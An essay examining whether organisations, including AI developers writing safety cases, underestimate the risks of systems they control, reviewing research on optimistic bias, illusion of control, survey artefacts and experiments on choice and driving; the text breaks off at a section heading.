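# Do organisations underestimate the risks of systems they build and control?

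## The claim and what it would take to establish it

Optimistic bias is a systematic tendency to estimate one's own risk as lower than the evidence supports. Psychologists have studied it mainly in individuals, for events such as illness and divorce. People's estimates of their own risk tend to look more optimistic when they believe they can control the event. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, companies commonly write the safety assessments for the systems they build, and they usually have more control over those systems than anyone else. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that their assessments also understate the risk.

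Suppose a company has designed and trained an AI model, tested it for several months, and can switch it off at any time. Before release, the safety staff estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model will cause serious harm in its first year. A reviewer who had no part in building the model has to decide how far to trust that estimate. The reviewer can see that the staff feel in control. Whether that is a reason to raise the estimate, and by how much, depends on several claims that are easy to confuse.

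### Terms

Perceived control is how far a person or organisation believes its actions can prevent an event or limit its harm. Actual control is how far those actions do change the probability or size of the harm. *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) makes much the same distinction, between subjective and objective control, in a framework for more than 100 related terms. Engineers who believe an off switch would stop any harm from their model have high perceived control, but their actual control is low if the model could do its damage before anyone reached the switch. Perceived control that exceeds actual control is an illusion of control, as when gamblers bet more if they roll the dice themselves (Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic, 2017, *What is unrealistic optimism?*).

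In *Perceived Control*, Thompson and Schlehofer divide perceived control into the belief that effective actions exist and the belief that one can carry them out. Testing a system's off switch supports a company's belief that switching it off works, but does little to show that the night shift would notice the trouble and act in time.

In a comparative judgement, people rate their own risk against that of the average peer, with no check against outcomes. A company makes one when it claims that its models are safer than its competitors' models. The psychologist William Klein notes in *Optimistic Bias* that researchers commonly define the bias in comparative terms, largely because a comparison is easier to measure. Weinstein, whose surveys of students began this line of research in 1980, asked for ratings of this kind. A person can also be optimistic in the absolute sense, by underestimating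 the objective chance of an event. The reviewer needs to know about the absolute error, because the safest company in a dangerous industry may still have underestimated its own risk by a factor of ten.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If engineers give each of 1,000 components a 1% chance of failing within a year and about ten fail, their estimates are well calibrated, at least on average. A single outcome is much weaker evidence. Jefferson and colleagues imagine a man who thinks that a fair die has a 1 in 2 chance of landing on six. He is wrong even if he then throws a six. Similarly, a year without an accident does not show that an estimated accident risk of 1 in 10,000 was right. An accident would not strictly refute the estimate either, though it would give a reviewer a strong reason to prefer a higher figure. A base rate, meaning how often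 the event occurs in the relevant population, helps, but people may disagree about which population is relevant for a new kind of system.

A self-assessment is a risk assessment by the organisation that builds or operates the system. It may take the form of a safety case, which Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define as an explicit argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. In a simple safety case, a developer might argue that a model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack, because it failed every test of the skills involved. The presumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to rebut it. A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim in the case. In this example, one defeater would be that the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability.

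Buhl and colleagues describe a process with three stages: the developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and a decision-maker such as the board reads it. Sometimes a regulator is both reviewer and decision-maker. A reviewer is anyone who checks a self-assessment without having built the system. Reviewers include internal teams, paid auditors, regulators and outside institutes, which differ a good deal in what they know and whom they answer to.

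### The argument and its four links

To get from a finding about individuals to a conclusion about the reviewer's 1 in 10,000, one needs all of the following:

1. People who feel in control of a hazard give lower estimates of its risk.
2. Those estimates are too low, and not merely lower than other estimates.
3. The error survives the steps from individual judgement to the document that the organisation issues.
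4. Reviewers do not remove it.

Each link in the claim needs its own evidence. The link between feeling in control and giving a lower estimate of risk has a fair amount of support. Klein and Helweg-Larsen's *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias* (2002) pooled 27 independent samples and found that greater perceived control went with greater optimistic bias, although the size of the relationship varied with factors such as nationality and the measure of bias. A research overview from Dickinson College adds that perceived control appears to affect mainly people's estimates of their own risk, and much less their estimates of the average person's.

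None of this shows that the estimates are too low. The same overview describes a survey of 813 people with poorly controlled hypertension, who rated their risk of a heart attack lower than that of similar people but higher than the risk the researchers calculated for them. Anyone who had seen only the comparative ratings would have raised the patients' estimates, which were already too high.

Another difficulty is that organisations may not repeat the errors of individuals. The figure of 1 in 10,000 may have come from an engineer who felt in control of the model, but other people probably handled it before it reached the reviewer. A colleague may have objected, a committee may have averaged several views, or a manager may have asked for a more cautious number. These steps can reduce an individual's error. They can also increase it, for example if the staff who worry most leave the project,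 or if everyone defers to the person who designed the safeguards. We can't learn which of these happens in companies from a laboratory study of individuals.

An error in the document also does not imply an error in the decision, because a competent reviewer might find the defeater that the developer missed. But Buhl and colleagues note that reviewers who are more independent, such as an ethics board, may have less time and less hands-on experience of the models than an internal safety team. So the reviewers least likely to share the builders' feeling of control may be poorly placed to check whether it is justified. They may also overcorrect, and a reviewer who multiplies every figure by ten will sometimes make a good estimate worse.

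The whole argument can be less likely than not even when each link is probable. Someone who gives each of the four links a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument a probability of about 0.41. If a link fails, the argument from perceived control fails too, but the company's estimate may still be too low for some other reason.

### Why a lower estimate can be correct

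Effective control reduces risk, and people who have it should say so. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) illustrate this with lung cancer in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*. The average person's risk is an average over smokers and non-smokers, so a non-smoker has good reason to rate their own risk lower, unless another risk factor outweighs the difference. People can control whether they smoke, and knowing what they have done about it informs them about their own risk. Harris and colleagues conclude that perceived control *should* affect how people compare themselves with others, even if nobody is biased. Klein adds that a woman with no risk factors for breast cancer who rates her risk below average may be accurate, or even too pessimistic if her risk is further below average than she thinks.

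The company's engineers may be in a similar position. They know about tests and safeguards that outsiders don't, and an outsider's estimate of the risk may be higher only for that reason.

Algebra can separate the justified part of a low estimate from the error. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm without safeguards, and let *c* be the fraction of cases in which the safeguards would prevent it. The true risk is *p*(1 − *c*). If the company has *p* right but believes the fraction is *b*, it will estimate the risk at *p*(1 − *b*). The true risk is then (1 − *c*)/(1 − *b*) times the estimate.

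Suppose the risk without safeguards is 1 in 100, and the company believes its safeguards would stop 99% of the harm. It would then estimate the remaining risk at 1 in 10,000. If the safeguards would actually stop 90%, the true risk is 1 in 1,000. The company is right that its control makes the system much safer, since the risk has fallen to a tenth of what it was, but it has underestimated the remaining risk by a factor of ten.

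How far a company underestimates its risk depends heavily on how much control it claims. If a company believes its safeguards stop 50% of the harm when they stop 41%, the gap is the same nine percentage points, but the true risk is only 18% above its estimate. A modest illusion of control therefore matters most for organisations that claim almost complete control of a hazard, and these may well have good safeguards.

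A belief about control can also change the control itself. Jefferson and colleagues imagine a man with a 60% chance of a heart attack who puts it at 30%. His confidence might lower his stress and bring the real chance down to 50%, so his optimism would help him even though his estimate would still be too low. Optimism can also increase a risk. Klein notes that, on several models of health behaviour, people who underestimate a risk are less likely to take precautions against it. A company that trusts its off switch may rehearse using it less often, which would make the switch less effective than when the company tested it.

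### Three causes of a low estimate

Suppose now that the estimate really is too low. It could have become so in at least three ways.

The staff may sincerely believe that the safeguards work better than they do, in which case they would stand by the figure in private.

The organisation may be deliberately reporting a figure it does not believe. A low number may help it obtain a licence or keep a launch date, while people inside the company use a higher one.

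The estimate may instead be low because of a selection effect. If a company assesses several designs, with honest errors in both directions, and chooses the one that looks safest, it will tend to choose one whose risk it has underestimated. Formal models of selection show how this happens even when the individual estimates are unbiased.

The remedy depends on which of these causes the underestimate. Staff with a mistaken belief need information they lack or have ignored, such as base rates from comparable systems, a record of their own past estimates, or a colleague whose job is to look for reasons the estimate could be wrong. Staff who knowingly misstate the risk already have the information, so a reviewer needs access to internal documents, and perhaps a regulator needs the power to penalise false figures. Penalties are less obviously useful against sincere error, although Jefferson and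 colleagues cite evidence that people assess themselves more accurately when others hold them accountable. A selection effect calls for a statistical correction to the estimate for the chosen design, generally a larger one when the company had many designs to choose from and its estimates were unreliable. More honest or better-trained staff would remove the need for that correction only if their estimates also became more precise.

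It is hard to tell from the published number alone which cause is responsible, but a company's conduct can offer a clue. Jefferson and colleagues argue that optimistic predictions are usually genuine beliefs, not just hopes, because people act on them, for instance by going without health insurance. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes a risk of 1 in 10,000 but privately plans for 1 in 100 probably does not believe its published figure. To test for selection, the ideal comparison would be with the designs the company rejected, but most of those are never built, so nobody learns how safe they would have been.

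### What each kind of evidence can show

Comparative surveys can show that people rate their own risk below that of others, and that the gap grows with perceived control. Without data on outcomes, they cannot show whose estimates are wrong. Experiments do better because the experimenter can hold actual control fixed and vary only the feeling of it. If participants then give lower risk estimates when they feel more in control, the feeling caused the difference. But the participants are still individuals doing an artificial task. Studies of managers and software developers involve people more like those whose judgement is used in real risk assessments.

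Formal theory of the firm can show that an organisation may underestimate risks even when none of its staff are biased, but not how often this happens.

Comparing an organisation's own estimates with recorded outcomes is the only direct test of their calibration, and it can be applied however the estimates were produced. It reveals little about why an estimate was wrong, and it works only where failures are frequent enough to count. In a sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues consider it unacceptable for a system to have a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. At a rate of exactly 1 in 10 million, one such event would be expected in ten million system-years. Nobody can check such a figure by waiting, so it has to be judged by the argument for it and by how accurate similar estimates have been for more common failures.

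Accident inquiries can obtain internal documents and question witnesses, so they are unusually good at determining whether an organisation was mistaken about a risk or misstated what it believed. But they begin only after something has gone wrong, so they miss equally confident assessments of systems that never failed. Studies of reviewers can show whether review changes an estimate, but showing that the new estimate is more accurate also requires outcomes or some other independent standard. Published risk assessments from frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable models, contain the companies' claims and sometimes a reviewer's assessment of them. They provide hardly any outcomes against which to check the claims about catastrophic harms.

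## Surveys that compare one's own risk with other people's

Most of the evidence that people feel safer when they feel in control comes from questionnaires. In a 1980 study by Neil Weinstein, 258 college students estimated how much their own chances of experiencing each of 42 events differed from their classmates' chances. On average, they thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the pleasant events, such as owning a home, and less likely to experience the unpleasant ones.

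Later surveys usually use a simpler question. In a typical example quoted by Harris and colleagues, students rate how likely they are to get heart disease compared with the average student of their age and sex. The scale runs from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely), with 0 for average risk. One student's −2 doesn't show that she is too optimistic, because she may exercise every day and have no family history of heart disease. But the mean of everyone's risks must equal the group's average risk, so it seems that their answers should average zero. When the mean for an unpleasant event is below zero, researchers conclude that the group is too optimistic, even though they can't tell which members are wrong.

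### The link with control

Weinstein also had a separate group rate how controllable his events were, and the students were more optimistic about the more controllable ones. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (1982), Weinstein asked 100 students about 45 threats to health and life. They rated their own risk as significantly below average for 34 of them. The bias was again larger for hazards that seemed controllable, and for those the students had no experience of.

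In Klein and Helweg-Larsen's meta-analysis of 27 samples, the strength of the link between perceived control and optimism depended on whether participants were students, how much at risk they were, their nationality, and the measure of bias. An earlier version of the analysis, from 2000, covered 21 studies and found a correlation of 0.49, according to Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd's *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates* (2001). That is a large correlation for psychology, and would mean that differences in perceived control are associated with about a quarter of the variation in optimism, but it is not the result for the 27 published samples. Because the strength of the link varied with who answered and how researchers measured the bias, no single average would transfer safely to a company.

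An average of this kind also doesn't show whether people who feel in control rate their own risk lower or other people's risk higher, since either change makes their answers more negative. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd therefore looked for studies that asked for the two estimates separately. They left out studies that compare controllable events with uncontrollable ones, because such events may also differ in how common or serious they are. McKenna made this kind of comparison when he asked drivers about sharp bends and burst tyres.

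Only three studies had usable results. In all of them, people who felt less in control gave higher estimates of their own risk. Among 84 Dutch high school students, the correlation between a general sense of control and estimated personal risk was −0.33, while the correlation with the estimate for other people was close to zero. In three samples of people who rated their chance of catching HIV, the correlations between sense of control and estimated personal risk ranged from −0.14 to −0.28. The correlations with estimates for other people were mostly weaker, although among 147 gay men they were just as strong.

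The review therefore supports the claim most relevant to self-assessments, that people who feel more in control of a risk tend to give lower estimates of their own risk. But the correlations are modest. Even a correlation of −0.33 leaves almost 90% of the variation in the estimates unexplained. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd also point out that no published study had yet tested the effect of perceived control by experiment. The surveys therefore can't show whether feeling in control lowers the estimate or whether people feel in control because they think their risk is low. Precautions that people have actually taken could also explain both the feeling of control and the low estimate.

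### Whose risk do people get wrong?

A large gap between people's estimates of their own risk and of other people's need not mean that they underestimate their own. Helweg-Larsen asked 48 American and 35 Danish students about unplanned pregnancy, HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Americans put their own risk at 12.6 on average and the average student's at 47.0. The Danes put theirs at 6.0 and the average student's at 13.6. Judged by the gap, the Americans were more than four times as optimistic as the Danes, yet they rated their own risk, if anything, higher. A reviewer who used the gap to decide whose estimates to raise would have chosen the Americans, mainly because they rated the average student's risk so much higher than the Danes did.

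Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd cite a few studies that compared people's estimates with their actual risks. In these studies, the bias seems to come more from overestimating other people's risk than from underestimating one's own. A company with the equivalent bias would judge its own safeguards accurately and its competitors' too harshly, so the reviewer would have no reason to change the company's figure for its own risk.

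At least one study found an effect in the other direction. Gerrard, Gibbons and Warner had some female Marines list every time they had had intercourse and what contraception they had used. Those who made the list gave lower estimates of their own risk of an unplanned pregnancy than those who did not, but their estimates for other women did not change. Their estimates of their own risk were also lower than the pregnancy rate in a comparable group of Marines. The researchers thought that the women had concentrated on their precautions and paid less attention to the lapses. A company team that has spent months listing its safeguards for a safety document could make the same mistake. This is only one study, though, and the comparable group's pregnancy rate is an imperfect measure of these women's risk.

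Experience of a hazard can also change estimates of personal risk. Three days after an earthquake in California, students at a university near the epicentre considered themselves as likely as anyone else to be seriously hurt in a natural disaster. A second group from the same university, asked three months later, thought they were less likely than others to be hurt. The two groups gave different estimates of their own risk but nearly the same estimates of other people's. The students' real risk probably changed much less than their estimates did, so at least one group was wrong, but the survey cannot show which. One explanation Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd consider is that a disaster weakens people's belief that they control what happens to them. If so, an organisation that has never had a serious accident may feel more in control than one with equally good safeguards that has just had one.

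### How accurate answers can look optimistic

A more basic objection is that the mean can fall below zero when nobody is wrong. Harris and Hahn (2011) showed in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* that unbiased people can, for purely statistical reasons, produce the pattern that researchers usually interpret as optimism. One reason is that the scale is too short, which they call scale attenuation.

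Take lung cancer, which about 6% of people in the UK get. Suppose that everyone knows their own future. The 6% who will get the disease circle +3, the highest number available. The other 94% have no risk at all, and cautiously circle −1. Harris and colleagues calculate the mean:

0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76

A researcher would call this group optimistic, even though its members know exactly what will happen to them. The mean could be zero only if the people who will get cancer circled a number nearly 16 times as far from zero as the others do, but the scale stops at 3.

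The same thing happens with companies. If 100 firms are perfectly informed and two of them will have a major accident, the mean is:

0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 1 = −0.92

In general, if a proportion *p* will suffer the event and people answer in this way, the mean is 4*p* − 1. This is negative when *p* is below a quarter, and approaches −1 as the event becomes rarer. The firms therefore look more optimistic the rarer the accident is, even though none of them has made a mistake. The length of the scale may matter in practice, since Otten and van der Pligt found more comparative optimism on a scale from −4 to +4 than on one from −100 to +100.

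The mean answer can be negative even if every firm draws the right conclusion from limited knowledge of its own risk. Suppose that an inspection gives a warning to 80% of the firms that will have an accident and to 20% of those that won't. If 2% of all firms will have an accident, about 21% get a warning, and their risk is 7.5%. The other 79% have a risk of about 0.5%, a quarter of the average. If these firms circle −1 and every firm with a warning circles +3, the mean is −0.15.

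The sample can also distort the result, even if the response scale has unlimited length. If researchers pick 100 firms at random from a large industry with a 2% accident rate, there is a 40% chance that fewer than two of them will have an accident and a 32% chance that more than two will. Harris and Hahn call this minority undersampling. The errors cancel over many surveys, because samples with too many firms that will have an accident tend to miss the expected number by more, but a single survey is more likely to make firms look too optimistic than too pessimistic. The problem is worse in small surveys, since a random sample of 20 firms has about a two-in-three chance of including none that will have an accident, and then all 20 could truthfully say that their risk is below average.

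The remaining problem, base rate regression, comes from errors in estimating how common an event is. Estimates of a very small probability can't fall below zero but can be far too high, so people's average estimate of a rare event tends to be too high. Suppose that the firms in the inspection example all believe the accident rate is 10% when it is 2%. Given that belief, a firm with a warning should put its own risk at 31%, and a firm without one at 2.7%. If the rate were 10%, 26% of firms would get a warning, and these estimates would average 10%. At the true rate of 2%, only 21% get one, so the average is 8.7%. In a survey, the firms would on average rate their own risk below the 10% they believe is typical, even though they overestimate it more than fourfold.

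### Why control should lower the ratings of unbiased people

If people knew nothing that distinguished them from the average person, they would all circle 0 and none of this could happen. Control is one of the main sources of such knowledge. A non-smoker who uses it to rate her risk of lung cancer below average is correct, and her answer contributes to the correlation between perceived control and "optimism".

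Suppose that power cuts and boiler explosions each strike 2% of firms a year. Firms can't prevent power cuts or predict who will have one, so they all circle 0. They can prevent most boiler explosions by careful maintenance. Nine firms in ten do this and have a risk of 1%, while the rest have a risk of 11%, so the average is still 2%. If the careful firms circle −1 and the careless ones +3, the mean is −0.6. The survey would then show optimism only about the hazard that firms control, even though every firm has judged its risk correctly.

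If the careless firms believe they are careful and also circle −1, the mean falls to −1. A tenth of the firms now have an illusion of control and underestimate their risk by a factor of 11. A reviewer would want to know this, but the illusion accounts only for the mean's fall from −0.6 to −1, and nobody could detect that change from the answers without inspecting the boilers.

The difficulty also affects studies that correlate people's sense of control with their estimates of their own risk. Firms that maintain their boilers will tend to report more control and less risk than firms that don't, and they will be right about both. The correlations in the meta-analysis could come from an illusion of control, from accurate knowledge of actual control, or from both.

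### Testing for wishful thinking

Researchers can distinguish the statistical artefacts from wishful thinking by asking about rare, pleasant events, such as getting a very high starting salary. Optimists should think these events are more likely to happen to them than to others. The artefacts make people look pessimistic about such events and optimistic about rare diseases, because most people won't experience a given rare event and the scale doesn't let the few who will balance the rest.

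Harris and colleagues asked 102 female students at Cardiff University to rate how likely they were, compared with the average, to experience each of 40 events, 26 of which came from Weinstein's list. They used a longer scale, from −5 to +5, which should have made the artefacts smaller. As in earlier surveys, the students rated themselves less likely than average to experience the unpleasant events (mean −0.32). But they also rated themselves less likely to experience the pleasant ones (mean −0.46). They gave their lowest ratings to marrying a film star, which they considered the rarest event on the list and only slightly undesirable.

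The students also estimated how common each event was, how much control people had over it, and how desirable it was. Perceived frequency explained 58.4% of the variance in the comparative ratings across the 40 events, and controllability a further 6%. Desirability explained none, but the effect of control depended on desirability, and this interaction explained another 4%. This makes sense if people use what control they have to get the things they want and avoid the rest. The 6% is uncertain, because the main effect of controllability narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.063) in the analysis that included all three ratings.

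This is good evidence that a wish to avoid bad events does not drive the comparative ratings, but weaker evidence that the students made no mistake. They may instead have been egocentric, thinking about their own low chance of a rare event and forgetting that everyone else's chance is low too. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that egocentrism would produce the same results here as the artefacts. If egocentrism is the explanation, the students' comparisons are faulty, but their estimates of their own risk may be accurate. The result also does not show whether the students' beliefs about control were correct, because the study has no data on what later happened to them.

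Harris and colleagues followed this with four experiments in which everybody had the same information, so private knowledge could not explain a difference. In one, 95 students looked at a grid of squares representing hospital beds, where black squares marked beds infected with a dangerous virus. Some estimated their own chance of getting an infected bed, and others estimated the chance for a student called Sarah. The first group's estimates were no lower than the second group's, and tended to be slightly higher. In two other experiments, some participants stood to lose £5 of their own if they drew a red counter from a bag. Their estimates were no lower than those of people thinking about another player, and in one experiment they were higher.

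These experiments avoid the artefacts, but they also remove nearly everything that could create a sense of control. Patients don't choose their beds, and being careful doesn't help anyone avoid a red counter. The results are evidence against the idea that people generally underestimate their own risk of bad outcomes, but they provide little evidence about people who have designed a safeguard and believe that it works.

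### How defenders of the bias reply

Weinstein, James Shepperd and two colleagues answered the criticism in *Taking Stock of Unrealistic Optimism* (2013). They distinguish several types of unrealistic optimism and argue that the objections mainly concern one of them, comparative optimism in a group. If a person's estimate is wrong by an objective standard, it is wrong whatever the shape of the response scale. Even for comparative optimism, they argue, the objections are much less serious than they seem, and the effect persists when researchers allow for the kind of sample and the response scale.

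Harris and colleagues accept the distinction between types, but reply that the great majority of research on optimism is about the comparative type. They also argue that the artefacts matter in practice, since desirability explained none of the variance in their own data. Their argument seems more convincing on the narrower question. A longer scale and a better sample help with two of the artefacts, but base rate regression would remain, and people with real control ought still to rate their risk lower. The defenders are right that none of this rules out absolute optimism, but other evidence is needed to establish it.

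One way to meet the objection is to compare desirable and undesirable events that are similar in other respects. In *Warmth and competence predict overoptimistic beliefs for out-group but not in-group members*, Dricu, Bührer and colleagues (2018) matched the events on frequency, controllability, emotional intensity and people's experience of them. Participants expected more of the good events than the bad ones for a fictional character who was warm and competent, and more of the bad than the good for one who was neither. So desirability can affect people's expectations even when good and bad events are similarly common. But participants were not judging their own future, and it is not obviously a mistake to expect a capable, friendly person to have a better life than an incapable, unfriendly one.

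Later surveys have mostly kept the original method. Hoorens, Scambler and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Optimism, Self-Superiority, Egocentric Impact Perception and Health Information Seeking*, questioned 8,696 Dutch speakers, nearly all in Belgium, during the first COVID-19 lockdown. As a group, they thought they were less likely than the average person of their age and gender to catch the virus, pass it on or become severely ill. The researchers argue that some people must be wrong if most claim to be safer than average, but they make an exception for distributions that are "extremely skewed". Needing a ventilator, one of the outcomes in the survey, is a plausible example. The participants also volunteered through social media, news outlets and the researchers' contacts, and people who volunteer for a long survey about a virus may be more careful than average.

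### What the ratings can say about rare accidents

The exception for skewed distributions applies to most of the accidents that worry regulators. In many industries, a few badly run plants probably carry much of the risk, so most plants are safer than average. If nearly all plants say they are, a reviewer learns very little about whether they underestimate their risk. Surveys in which security executives compare their own company with others have the same limitation, as does a finding that the executives who feel most in control give the most favourable comparisons.

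Price, Pentecost and Voth report in *Perceived event frequency and the optimistic bias* (2002) that optimistic bias was larger for rarer events when people compared themselves directly with an average peer, but larger for more common events when they estimated the two risks separately. Two surveys of the same firms could therefore give opposite results on whether rare accidents attract more optimism than common ones, because they used different questions.

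Researchers could improve on these surveys by asking every firm in an industry whether its risk is lower than the median firm's. No more than half of the firms can be safer than the median, however skewed the risks are, so if 80 out of 100 claim to be, at least 30 are wrong. Researchers could show this without waiting for an accident. The 30 firms would be wrong about their rank, but they may have estimated their own risk correctly and underestimated how safe the others are.

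## Experiments that vary control

In a survey, a firm that maintains its boilers well gives the same answers as a firm that only believes it does. An experimenter avoids this problem by deciding how much control people have. Nobody can influence a fair lottery, so a player who claims to is mistaken. The experimenter can also let a randomly chosen half of the players pick their own tickets, so that earlier precautions can't explain why those players are more confident than the rest.

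### Games of chance

The psychologist Ellen Langer ran the experiments that gave the illusion of control its name. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as an expectation of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". This definition doesn't require a belief that one has control, since a player may be overconfident simply because she feels lucky. Langer predicted that people would become overconfident in games of chance that resembled games of skill, for example by including an opponent, a choice, familiar materials or active involvement.

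In one experiment, people bet more on drawing a higher card than their opponent when the opponent acted nervous than when the opponent acted confident. In another, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others were handed one. When the seller later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, and the others asked for $1.96. In a third, receiving a three-digit lottery number one digit a day for three days made people more confident than receiving it all at once.

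Many similar experiments followed. Presson and Benassi's 1996 meta-analysis of the early ones and Stefan and David's 2013 meta-analysis of later ones both found an illusion of control on average. But most studies after Langer's relied on people's ratings of their confidence or control, often collected after the game had ended, and averaging many studies doesn't remove any flaw that most of them share.

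The order of wins and losses can matter too. In another experiment from 1975, Langer and Jane Roth asked students to predict coin tosses and rigged the feedback so that everyone seemed to be right equally often. Students whose successes came early rated their own predicting ability higher than students whose successes came late did. In *Outcome sequences and illusion of control*, Eben, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment online, with an analysis plan registered in advance. They found the effect again, but it was smaller, at most about half a standard deviation. A company might likewise give too much credit to safeguards that happen to work in the first few trials.

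### Does choosing a ticket create a false belief?

The office workers' prices don't show what they believed about their chances of winning. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2020) points out that those who chose their ticket may simply have liked the player on it, or expected to regret selling it if it won.

People may also value control for its own sake. In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) let participants choose whether their payment depended on their own answer to a quiz question or on somebody else's, and found that people would give up money to control their own payoff. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli estimate that at least 68% of the apparent overconfidence in their experiment was deliberate overreporting by people who wanted the prize to depend on themselves. A company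 that prefers its own safeguards to an outside supplier's may have a similar motive, even if it doesn't believe its own are better.

Klusowski and colleagues then ran 17 preregistered experiments with 10,825 participants. In one, people either picked or received a number from one to six and could bet up to 50 cents on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. Choice also made no difference in lotteries whose odds were unknown or hard to work out, or with identical-looking chocolates.

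Crude measures probably don't explain this result, because bets did respond to choice when choice gave people some control. The researchers tested this by giving the six numbers different chances of winning, from 10% to 60%. People who could choose their number bet 25 cents on average, and the others bet 20. When every number had the same 35% chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

The researchers did find an apparent illusion of control when they asked for probabilities. In a lottery with three identical boxes, one containing a dollar, people who chose a box put their chance of winning at 35.6% on average, while people who received one at random put theirs at 32.1%. About three-quarters of the participants correctly answered one in three, and the difference came from a minority who thought that some boxes were luckier than others.

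Suppose one person in five believes, before choosing, that the middle box has a 50% chance of winning and the other two have 25% each, while everyone else thinks all three are equally likely to win. If everyone chooses a box, the people who favour the middle one take it, and the average estimate is 36.7%. If everyone receives a random box, the average is 33.3%. The choosers look more optimistic, although choosing has changed nobody's mind. In their last two experiments, Klusowski and colleagues asked some participants for estimates before they had a box. Participants who had already chosen gave no higher estimates for the box they considered most likely to win. The same selection effect could lead a company to overrate a safeguard it adopted because it already thought that safeguard was the best.

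Other researchers have also had trouble finding the illusion. *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, describes four experiments in which Kühberger and three colleagues failed to reproduce Langer's choice effect. In *Click'n'Roll* (2016), Filippin and Crosetto used a task in which people decide how many boxes to collect when one of them hides a bomb that would wipe out their earnings. Participants took no more risk when they could control how the uncertainty was resolved than when they couldn't.

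Choice alone therefore seems to create little or no illusion of control. This is weaker evidence about companies than it may appear, because people who build a safeguard do much more than choose it. They act, see what happens and have to work out how much of the outcome they caused.

### Drivers and passengers

Driving is closer to this situation because drivers can prevent many accidents. McKenna (1993), in *It won't happen to me*, used it to separate the illusion of control from general optimism. General optimism should make people expect to avoid accidents both as drivers and as passengers, whereas an illusion of control should make them feel especially safe only when driving. According to the summary in *Guilt and Shame of What Might Have Been in Optimistic Offender Drivers* (Criado del Valle, 2021), people thought they were less likely than others to have an accident as drivers, but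 not as passengers. They also thought they were safer than others mainly in accidents that a driver can do something about. McKenna concluded that there was clear evidence for an illusion of control and none for general optimism. Doğan (2006), in *Illusion of Control, Optimism Bias and Their Relation to Risk-Taking Behaviors*, also found that 307 Turkish drivers judged the risk differently when they imagined being the driver and the passenger.

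The comparison shows that control matters more than general optimism, but without accident records it can't show how many of the drivers were wrong, so the word "illusion" is too strong for these results. As in the surveys, most drivers may really be safer than average and know it from their own habits, while passengers who know nothing about their driver have good reason to expect an average risk.

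Feeling in control may also change how much risk people accept. Horswill and McKenna (1999), in *The effect of perceived control on risk taking*, showed 96 drivers videos of traffic and measured their preferred speed, how closely they would follow another car, the gaps they would pull into and when they would overtake. Participants who imagined that they were driving accepted more risk than those who imagined being passengers. The imagined seat did not affect anyone's driving skill, but a driver can sensibly accept a smaller gap than a passenger would, because the driver knows what the car is about to do.

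Betting experiments can rule out this explanation by making the odds equal. In *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty*, one group bet on random events and another on their own answers to general knowledge questions. People took markedly more risk on their own answers, even though the bets were statistically the same. They may have overrated their answers, or they may have liked betting on themselves, as the participants in *The Control Premium* did. Either tendency could lead a company's staff to approve a riskier test because they would be the ones running it.

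Nordgren, van der Pligt and van Harreveld (2007) separated control over a risk from voluntary exposure to it, which usually accompanies control. Someone who decides to ride on the back of a friend's motorcycle has chosen the risk but has little control over it once they set off. In the studies, control over the outcome was associated with lower perceived risk, but voluntary exposure was associated with higher perceived risk, apparently because people expected to regret a harm they had brought on themselves. A company that releases a new product has chosen the risk and also has some control over it. Its staff may feel safer because they can withdraw the product, but more worried because they didn't have to release it. Experiments that vary control and voluntary exposure together could therefore underestimate how much control itself lowers perceived risk.

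### When people really have control

In most experiments on games of chance, participants have no control over the outcome. They can't believe they have less than none, so any mistake they make about their control must be an overestimate. To find out whether people generally overestimate their control, researchers also need to test people who have a lot of it.

*Keeping the illusion of control under control* (Gino, Sharek and Moore, 2011) reports three studies that varied how much control people had. Don Moore describes one of the tasks in Charles Schwab's podcast episode *Lucky Loonie*. In each round, participants decided whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. The researchers set the probabilities, so they knew exactly how much control each person had. In one condition, the light came on in 25% of the rounds when people pressed the button, and never when they didn't.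 In another, it came on in 75% of the rounds when they pressed. Participants overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a great deal.

In another post, *The illusion of the illusion of control*, Collins (2016) describes a version of the experiment in which clicking a mouse could change the colour of a screen. People overestimated their control when clicking worked 0% or 15% of the time, underestimated it when clicking worked 85% of the time, and judged it accurately only when clicking worked every time.

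Control in such a task is the probability that the light comes on if you press the button, minus the probability that it does if you don't. If the light comes on 75% of the time either way, the button does nothing. But a person who presses it in nearly every round will see many successes and have little to compare them with. In 1979 Alloy and Abramson found that students who weren't depressed tended to claim control over a light that came on often, even when nothing they did affected it. The same mistake is easy to make about rare accidents. Suppose a plant would avoid an accident in 99 years out of 100 without a safety system, and in 999 out of 1,000 with one. Its staff will see almost only years without accidents either way, so they can't learn from those years how much the system helps.

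Journals have retracted several of Francesca Gino's papers on other subjects because of concerns about the data, which is a reason to be careful with the findings of Gino and colleagues. She denies misconduct. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators report who handled the data in their joint papers, Moore says that Gino handled all the data files for this one. He also says that a new, preregistered replication of the second study "largely" gave the same results. The main finding therefore doesn't rest only on the original data, but no comparable replication of the other two studies supports it yet.

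### Why imperfect knowledge produces both errors

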